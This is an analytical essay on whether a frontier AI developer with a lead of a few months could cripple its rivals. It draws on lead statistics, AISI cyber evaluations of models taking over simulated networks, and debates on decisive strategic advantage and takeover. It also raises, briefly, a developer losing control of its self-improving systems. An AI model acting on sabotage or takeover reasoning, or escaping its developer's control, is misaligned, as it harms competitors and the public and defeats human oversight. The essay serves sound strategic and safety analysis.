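# Could an AI developer with a lead of months cripple its competitors? Cyberattacks, sabotage, propaganda and acquisition

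## What a lead is, and what it would take to cripple a rival developer

A few organisations, mostly companies in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, and one of them is usually somewhat ahead. Suppose that developer A is three to six months ahead of developer B. A's systems write better software than B's, find more flaws in other people's software and do more of the work of building the next model. Could A use these systems to slow B down, break its operation or take it over? And would B still be unable to compete a year or two later?

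Both are frontier developers, meaning organisations that train models at or near the best existing capability. A's lead is the number of months B needs to reach the capability A has now. The capability gap is the difference in what their systems can do at the same moment, and the same lead can go with a small gap or a large one. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes A about 1.4 times as capable as B on that measure, but if it doubles every two months, A is eight times as capable. Leads at the top look short at present, since first place on one widely cited index of model capability changed hands again in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

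The question goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Such a project would need what he called a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom thought the outcome depended on the gap between the front-runner and the next project, and he noted that the leader in past technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Researchers still dispute whether a lead of months could produce such an advantage.

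Crippling a rival is a smaller feat. It means stopping B from competing at the frontier for long enough that B cannot recover its position, whatever happens to everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which the holder of a decisive advantage could forcibly stop all other AI programmes. That is close to true by definition, but it is much less obvious that a developer with a few months' lead, and no decisive advantage yet, could stop even one competitor. Suppressing rivals may come before a decisive advantage and help produce it. In the argument Delaney sets out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a side with a big enough lead in AI first interferes with its adversaries' AI development, then builds its economic and military superiority while they are held back.

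### What an AI project needs in order to continue

B depends on eight things, some of which it could replace far faster than others. The replacement times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and only the one for rebuilding compute is based on measurements.

| What B needs | How B would replace it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | Restore them from a copy | Hours to days, if a clean copy exists |
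| Data | Restore from a copy, or buy and collect again | Days with a copy, months without |
| Compute (chips, data centres, power) | Rent elsewhere, or rebuild | Weeks to months to rent, if anyone has capacity to spare; one to several years to rebuild |
| Staff | Hire and train | Months, longer for a whole team |
| Money | Raise it from investors or lenders | Weeks to months, while they still believe in B |
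| Customers | Win them back | Months to years |
| Legal permission | Appeal, negotiate or relocate | As long as the authority likes |
| Public standing | Rebuild trust | Years |

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Deleting B's weights therefore achieves little unless A deletes every copy. Methods are even harder to take away. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, so A can learn B's techniques without B losing them. B's trust in its copies is more vulnerable. Delaney notes that a saboteur who plants malicious code in a training run, or merely claims to have done so, may leave the victim unwilling to use its own model for sensitive work.

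Compute is slow to replace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which has the best public figures, gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for large AI sites to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The low end is xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site, so it may be optimistic. If B lost the machines at a site but kept the building and power supply, it might be able to refit the site in about 150 days, provided it could get the chips. Epoch AI allows that long by default between a finished roof and running equipment, to cover fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Starting again on new land could take far longer, because the site would have to wait for electricity. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* gives a US average of four years from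 a developer's first request to delivered power.

Large data centres have already been lost to attack. In early March 2026 drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon immediately warned of a "prolonged" recovery. Six months later, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reported that the company still had no date for full restoration and was telling customers to move elsewhere. Cruise missiles had hit the Bahrain site in the meantime, so repair time doesn't account for all of the delay there. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports permanent data loss in both countries. Most customers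 were working again, though, because they had restored backups in other regions.

An AI developer could do only part of what those customers did. Its files would survive in the same way, but frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and B would have to find that many available. Without them the files are worth much less. Delaney likewise argues that a country short of compute might fail to compete even if it stole the leader's models. How long a developer would need to recover is uncertain, and Barnett and Scher list the time it takes to build an AI data centre or to produce chips at home among their open research questions.

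The remaining items are harder to quantify. Staff have knowledge that no backup contains, though colleagues who share it keep it when a researcher leaves. Funding and customers depend on each other, and the sums are now so large that a loss of confidence could do real damage. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post comparing Anthropic and OpenAI, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion, against revenue running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI's at $750 billion, against about $70 billion. Each company has committed roughly eleven times its annual revenue. A developer in that position can survive a bad month, but it needs investors and customers to keep expecting growth.

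Legal permission is unusual in that B can lose it overnight without anyone touching a machine. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its model releases because it lost access to advanced chips when the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting data-centre capacity to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which relays the report from Reuters, adds that the region now has spare computing capacity, though Zhipu is not allowed to use those chips.

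### Delay, degradation, lasting disablement, absorption

An attack on B could end in any of four ways, and the differences between them are large.

The mildest is delay, in which B loses time and then carries on with everything it had before. Delaney, writing about sabotage between states, counts sabotage as a success only if it sets the target back by at least six months. That is a demanding threshold here, because it is at least as long as A's entire lead. If B trails by four months and stands still for six while A keeps going, B restarts ten months behind, less whatever it can regain from published research or by distillation (training its own model on the outputs of A's). Zhipu's postponed releases are a delay, at least so far.

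Degradation leaves B in business but less effective for as long as the cause persists. Its compute costs more, or its best people have left, or it cannot rely on its own models. B still releases new systems, but they are worse than they would have been, and the lag may grow a little with each release.

Only lasting disablement and absorption count as crippling B. In lasting disablement, B cannot train or run frontier models for so long that it has lost its competitive position by the time it resumes. The company may well survive by selling older models or something else. Absorption also ends B as a competitor, but A takes over its people, chips and weights, and so gains much of what B loses.

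Whether an attack delays a rival or disables it depends on how fast the field is moving at the time. A developer can survive a year's standstill if progress is gradual and followers can copy most of it. It might not survive if AI systems were by then doing most of the work of improving AI, because a small lead could then compound into a much larger one. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises this possibility for the United States.

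### Who is attacking whom

When both companies are in one country, they answer to the same government, courts, police and competition law. They may also buy chips and cloud services from the same suppliers. A has lawful tools that it would lack if B were abroad, above all buying B, but B can go to court. Barnett and Scher describe a roughly similar setting, a "Light-Touch" world of private developers and limited regulation. They doubt it can last because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic weight.

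When a company acts against a foreign company, no common authority governs both. The attacker's government may ignore the attack or even help, and the target's government may treat it as the act of a hostile state, whoever ordered it. Governments also have powers that companies lack. In the Zhipu case, a government department closed off the rented chips with a rule that no American competitor could have issued, however good its models were.

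National projects have the support of intelligence services and armed forces. Most of the literature concerns this third case, usually with the laggard attacking the leader. The best-known idea is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and that this threat deters such bids. In Delaney's version, the United States leads and China sabotages it. This literature is a good guide to how fragile data centres are, because the damage is the same whoever causes it, but it is less useful for judging a leader's motives. A laggard that fears subjugation has reason to take wild risks, whereas a leader that expects to win anyway has a lot to lose. Delaney also warns that treating the United States as a single actor is a simplification, since private companies there make many of the key decisions.

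### What a successful campaign requires

In all three cases A would have to meet the same three conditions.

The capability gap between A's means of attack and everything that protects B must be large enough for the task. B's protection includes defences it can buy from a third developer that is only weeks behind A, so a general lead on benchmarks may not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about decisive advantage, arguing that very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent with today's systems but still fail against one whose systems are only slightly behind. Barnett and Scher also treat turning a capability lead into a decisive one as a separate problem, which a national project would still face after securing the lead. Some tools, however, need hardly any gap. Iran wrecked Amazon's data centres without a lead in AI, and A can outbid B for a supplier with money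 alone.

The damage must also outlast B's efforts to repair it. B starts repairs on the first day, so A gains very little by attacking anything that B can restore from a copy. To do better, A has to hit something slow to replace, strike again before B has finished repairs, or use the interval to get so far ahead that B's recovery no longer matters. But each further attack teaches B more about how A operates and leaves more evidence of who is responsible.

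Finally, A must survive the response. It needs the same eight things as B, and its data centres are no sturdier than B's. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. The danger is greater between states. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that nations that see themselves falling behind will consider sabotage and even missile strikes.

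The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Delaney ranks a state's options by severity, from cyberattacks, through covert sabotage and killing researchers, up to missile and nuclear strikes. Delaney judges the severe options much less likely than the mild ones, in large part because states fear escalation. A cyberattack that B's engineers undo within a week might draw little reaction, but destroying B's largest data centre could set B back by a year or more, and no government involved could ignore that.

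## How long leads last and how much capability a few months buys

Nobody can measure a developer's lead over a competitor until the competitor has caught up. Most published figures instead measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast of the follower's compute, talent and speed. The two gaps are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did.

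### Leads between the top companies

The best forward-looking evidence is how long a record stands before another model beats it. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at just over three months.

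These stays are for individual models, and a developer can lead for longer by overtaking its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1-mini and then o1 kept OpenAI in front for more than six months, from September 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared at the end of March 2025. Globaia, using Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 changes of leading developer since March 2023, an average of three months or a little more per stay, including GPT-4's year in front. Between American companies, then, a lead of three months is normal and a lead of six is rare.

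### Leads over Chinese developers

The best-documented foreign models trailing those of American companies are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers make the strongest ones in these comparisons. The measurements are all retrospective, matching an open-weight model with an earlier closed model of about the same ability.

Epoch AI uses its general index, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does much the same with a competing index from Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested computer security for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks and running it through simulated attacks on whole networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both general and cyber ability. The newest figure, on Epoch AI's *Open-weight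 models* page, comes from a cyber version of its index.

| Measured by | Published | Follower | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | General | 3.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
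| CAISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The trend is unclear. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capability for models from most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. But AISI warned that this narrowing did not predict whether open-weight developers would match the unusually large jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's longer estimate from October is consistent with that warning, though the two organisations' tests differ too much for a firm comparison.

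Followers will probably need longer to reach the current frontier than the table suggests. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight models were four months and 8 index points behind. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, a follower would need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

It also matters which ability the lead is in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. Government testers then examined the model's cyber skills, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of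 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put them significantly below those of the newest frontier models. An attacker would care far more about the cyber result than about the earlier benchmark scores.

### From months to capability

Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every T months and that A is L months ahead. A is then where B will be after L more months on the same curve, so the ratio between them is

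ratio = 2^(L / T).

The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI estimates it for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with software tasks, for which data from the non-profit METR give a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months if Mythos Preview is included.

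| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that task length doubles every four months, a developer seven weeks ahead of that level, the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, could handle tasks of about 21 minutes. A developer six months ahead could handle tasks of about 45 minutes, and one a year ahead tasks of just over two hours. If AI systems take over more of AI research, the doubling time could shorten, and the same lead would give a larger gain in capability.

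These ratios compare the length of the tasks each model can finish, and there is no reason to expect A to do 2.8 times as much damage to a rival because its horizon is 2.8 times as long. If getting into B's systems would take an expert three weeks, a model that can finish 45-minute tasks is scarcely more useful than one that can finish 16-minute tasks. But if the job is just within A's range and just beyond B's, even a small ratio could matter a great deal, because A might find the weakness in B's systems before B does.

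AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI can calculate a horizon only if it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because success rates are too high without the limit.

Neither developer in a contest would observe that limit, which matters because models do better when they can work for longer. A follower can make up part of its deficit by using more computing time, and a leader with more chips can extend its advantage in the same way. The follower may also pay much less per attempt. In AISI's network tests, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so B could make around seventy attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra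 attempts would help if the cheaper model fails through bad luck, but not much if there is a step it cannot do at all.

### How long one cyber capability stayed exclusive

In April 2026, two American companies reached the same difficult capability within weeks of each other. AISI tested both companies' models on "The Last Ones", an exercise that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

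The best model before April was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the new model completed 22 steps on average and finished every step in three of ten runs, the first complete runs by any model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the exercise in two of ten runs and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks. In May, AISI reported three complete runs for GPT-5.5, the same as Mythos Preview's original score. Anthropic was the only developer publicly known to have this capability for two to three weeks.

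By May AISI had tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finished the exercise in six runs out of ten. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had regained its lead, because if the new version and GPT-5.5 were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference that large in Anthropic's favour about one time in five. The results of AISI's second network exercise, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence. The new version completed it in three runs out of ten, and no model had completed it before.

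Zhipu AI was further back. Its GLM-5.2, released in June, did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, AISI found that it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. So Anthropic's lead on the same exercise was weeks over OpenAI and more than two months over Zhipu AI. There would have been more time for a campaign against Zhipu AI, provided that it could not get help from a more advanced developer.

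Two or three weeks is very little time to plan and carry out an attack that cripples a company, even for a developer that withholds its model from everyone except chosen defenders. But these weeks are counted between announcements, and either company may have had the capability for some time before. The exercise is also easier than attacking a real target, because nobody is defending the network and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A frontier developer's network ought to be well defended, and AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack such a network. It concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

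### How followers catch up

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short given the difference in spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies that are so heavily outspent stay as close as they do.

Competitors catch up partly by using published research and partly because they know a result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power.

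Even a developer that knew the leader's recipe on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, in Epoch AI's example, while the leader kept working. The median stay at the top is shorter than three months, so the leading American companies can't be relying mainly on copying each other's finished models. They must be working on similar improvements at the same time, and secrecy would do little to extend a lead over a rival that is already doing similar work.

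Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move to leading companies as well as away from them, and the richer companies can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leaked methods also don't save followers much trial and error, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

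Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, probably helps followers most. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, into smaller models. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8%, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for this kind of distillation.

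In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens, twenty-five times the amount in the R1 example. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and we can't tell from the number of tokens how much MiniMax's models improved. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation helps a follower as much as having several times more compute would, but not ten times more. The benefit is limited partly because a model learns much of its reasoning by trial and error on its own attempts, and the follower has to do that training itself.

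Distillation also works only on capabilities the follower can access. That may be why Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on breaking into software. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A leader that withheld its cyber capabilities but sold access to all its others would lose its general lead faster than its cyber lead.

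Stealing A's model weights would bypass these obstacles. The thief would immediately have A's model, even if A had never released it, and A's lead over the thief would shrink to whatever A had built since the theft. As Delaney points out, the thief would still need enough compute to run the model widely. It also would not automatically learn how to build the next one.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

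All these measurements were made on models that a developer has released or lent to testers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5, which has the same base model as its more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that the public version has extra safeguards for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the questions they flag. A customer trying to measure or copy Fable 5's hacking skills will therefore get some answers from a weaker model.

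Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* relays a similar caution from Epoch AI that the four-month figure probably understates the gap, because closed developers keep their most advanced models out of the comparison. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks also understate the distance between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. Some of that difference may be spurious, because private testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may serve degraded versions. If the correction is right, though, a four-month lag is really almost eight months, and with a four-month doubling time the leader's advantage in task length rises from twofold to nearly fourfold.

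Public releases could overstate or understate the gap between two closed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models, so a company that looks three months behind in public may be level in private, or six months behind. The gap can also change without any release, as it did when AISI received the newer version of Mythos Preview. A developer planning to attack a close rival can test the models its rival sells but not its rival's unreleased ones, so it might begin a campaign in the mistaken belief that it is ahead.

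## The argument that a short lead could be decisive

If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, a developer three months ahead has AI that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. That is useful, but hardly enough to cripple the rival. People who think a lead of months could be decisive expect the doubling time to shrink, because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same three-month lead would mean handling tasks eight times as long.

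A short lead could quickly become a large gap in capability. Suppose that developers A and B each double their capability every four months until their systems can do most of the research, and every month after that. A reaches that threshold three months before B, and at that point is 1.7 times as capable. Over the next three months, A doubles its capability three times while B is still doubling every four months. When B reaches the threshold, A is eight times as capable, although its lead is still three months.

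A then has to use its advantage while it lasts. If growth continues at the new pace, A stays eight times as capable as B. If growth slows again because the easy improvements have run out, B reaches the same point three months later and A is again only 1.7 times as capable.

### Versions of the argument

Bostrom's 2014 version of the argument depends on how long the transition to very capable AI takes. If it took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would probably finish before the next one had begun, whereas if it took years, several projects would go through it at the same time.

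Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI rapidly accelerated its own development, because systems could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. They also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". Both men were writing about the United States and its allies competing with China.

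In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues also cite, Anthropic similarly predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. There is little sign of this yet, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's record cyber result of April 2026 within about three weeks.

Most of these writers were considering power over a rival state or the whole world. Even if a short lead wouldn't give a developer that much power, it could still be enough to cripple a single competitor.

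### Kokotajlo's model

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead could be decisive even if AI progress was gradual and many projects shared in it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave a chance of 30% or more that one project would become able to take over the world, although many people concluded from the same forecast that no single project could dominate.

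He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the most powerful nation could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

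Kokotajlo admitted he was no historian. The thought experiment also leaves out supply. A mechanised army sent back 30 years would soon need fuel and spare parts that nobody at the time could produce in quantity. An AI developer also depends on outside suppliers, most obviously for chips.

He then explained how a project might get so far ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use its own hoard plus everything published. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries.

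The argument works only if the leader can keep its secrets and fund its work. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its own atomic bomb. England had failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project. He also argued that a leading project could run on investors' money for about five years, citing DeepMind, whose parent company was then covering losses of around a billion dollars a year.

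In the scenario Kokotajlo found most plausible, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's one-year lead narrows to six months as progress accelerates. He likened those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But his own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years his historical argument requires.

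Christiano's main objection was economic. Companies let others use their technology because the income pays for more research, so a project that kept its technology to itself would fall behind competitors that sold theirs. Investors could not replace that income for long in a rapidly growing economy, because anyone rich enough to fund the leader one year would be relatively poor a few years later. Christiano also doubted that one project could win through compute. If power depended mainly on compute, a project with more of it than everyone else would already account for a large part of the world's spending and look more like a coalition of states than a company.

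Kokotajlo largely accepted the point about investors but replied that a government could tax the growing economy and put the money into a secret project. Another participant suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works. Frontier developers now do this by selling access to their models, although others can use distillation to obtain part of what the developers are trying to protect.

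The two men disagreed less about national projects. Christiano thought it quite possible that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of corporations.

### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later decided that a key step was wrong. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has that the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to catch up.

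Suppose A has 100 ideas that B lacks, and B acquires 100 ideas a year. A is then one year ahead. If B's rate rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put A only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, A would need 1,000 ideas that B lacks.

Whether A can do that depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares projects that all hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

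The formula in the previous section implies that the capability gap does not grow if the lead shrinks by the same factor that progress speeds up.

| Doubling time | Gap if the lead stays at three months | Lead if it shrinks in proportion | Gap in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | About 6 weeks | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | About 3 weeks | 1.7 times |

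The argument for a decisive lead therefore needs the acceleration to come mainly from work that A keeps to itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. Some readers thought the central claim of his post still held, and he agreed that a gradual transition could still produce a decisive advantage. But he said that his main argument for this had failed, and that the corrected version supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least where many projects share in the progress.

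Today's frontier developers are somewhere between the two cases. Published research, departing staff and distillation all shorten the lead. But where the leading American companies make similar improvements independently, the lead in time stays roughly constant, as with the identical cars, so the gap in capability could still grow if progress accelerated.

### Why a large gap might still not be enough

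*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses numbered levels of capability to explain its doubts about a narrow lead. In its example, a developer at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but not one at level 29. If each level were one doubling of capability, capability would have to double about every six days for a three-month lead to equal fifteen levels.

The paper adds that catching up may be easier than leading. If each further gain takes more compute and data than the last, the leader needs more of both to advance, while followers can learn from its models. A follower might also steal those models. The paper describes five levels of security, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and could hardly reach level four or five within a few months.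 The paper acknowledges that these arguments are not conclusive. AI might improve a developer's security, or find more efficient algorithms without needing ever more compute and data.

Military power also takes time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that AI is unlikely to produce rapid military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics is improving too slowly for anyone to produce them quickly. Three months is too short to build a factory, however clever A's systems become. This is a serious problem for a national project that wants to defeat another country, but much less of one for a developer that needs only software to damage its competitors.

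Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely fast leap in capability and a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. If the gains were gradual, other states could keep up by developing their own systems, or could see that they were losing and intervene. They also expect gradual gains to spread across borders, so that a country can remain competitive without being at the frontier. A company attacking a competitor does not have to prevent nuclear retaliation, but the point about speed still applies, because a rival that can see itself falling behind has time to buy help, merge or complain to the authorities.

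The leading developer might also lose control of its own systems. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this becomes more likely the faster AI improves itself. A developer that cannot control its best systems cannot use them to cripple its competitors, even if they are powerful enough to do so.

A shortage of compute could prevent the gap from opening. Automated researchers can propose experiments quickly, but they need chips to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. It also discusses evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping once a developer lacked the compute to use them, and A's advantage would level off until it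 obtained more chips.

Supporters of the argument reply that AI could also speed up chip design and production. It may eventually do so, but large data centres currently take one to several years to build. Within a lead of months, A is limited to roughly the chips it already has or can rent. A compute shortage would also affect B, so the developer that started with more chips would keep an advantage.

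### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also test whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and estimate its strength by multiplying three quantities:

- **The return to research** is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The authors put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
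- **The response of research to capability** is how much more effective research effort a better model provides. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The response of capability to algorithms** is how much better models become as algorithms improve. They estimate 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1, which requires the unknown quantity to be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

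The authors then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey the following year, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but the authors think the engineers probably exaggerated, so the true figure may be lower. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

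The estimate is an average over more than a year, so it could hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, and they call their own calibration very loose.

The 15% threshold is also stricter than a developer planning an attack would need. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up some parts of research until the remaining parts become the bottleneck. A spurt of a few months could give A a temporary advantage at the right moment, even if the acceleration then ended. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI could accelerate first in areas where results are easy to check, including software and mathematics. If so, A could gain a large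 lead in software skills, which would be useful for attacking computers, without becoming much better at running factories or persuading governments.

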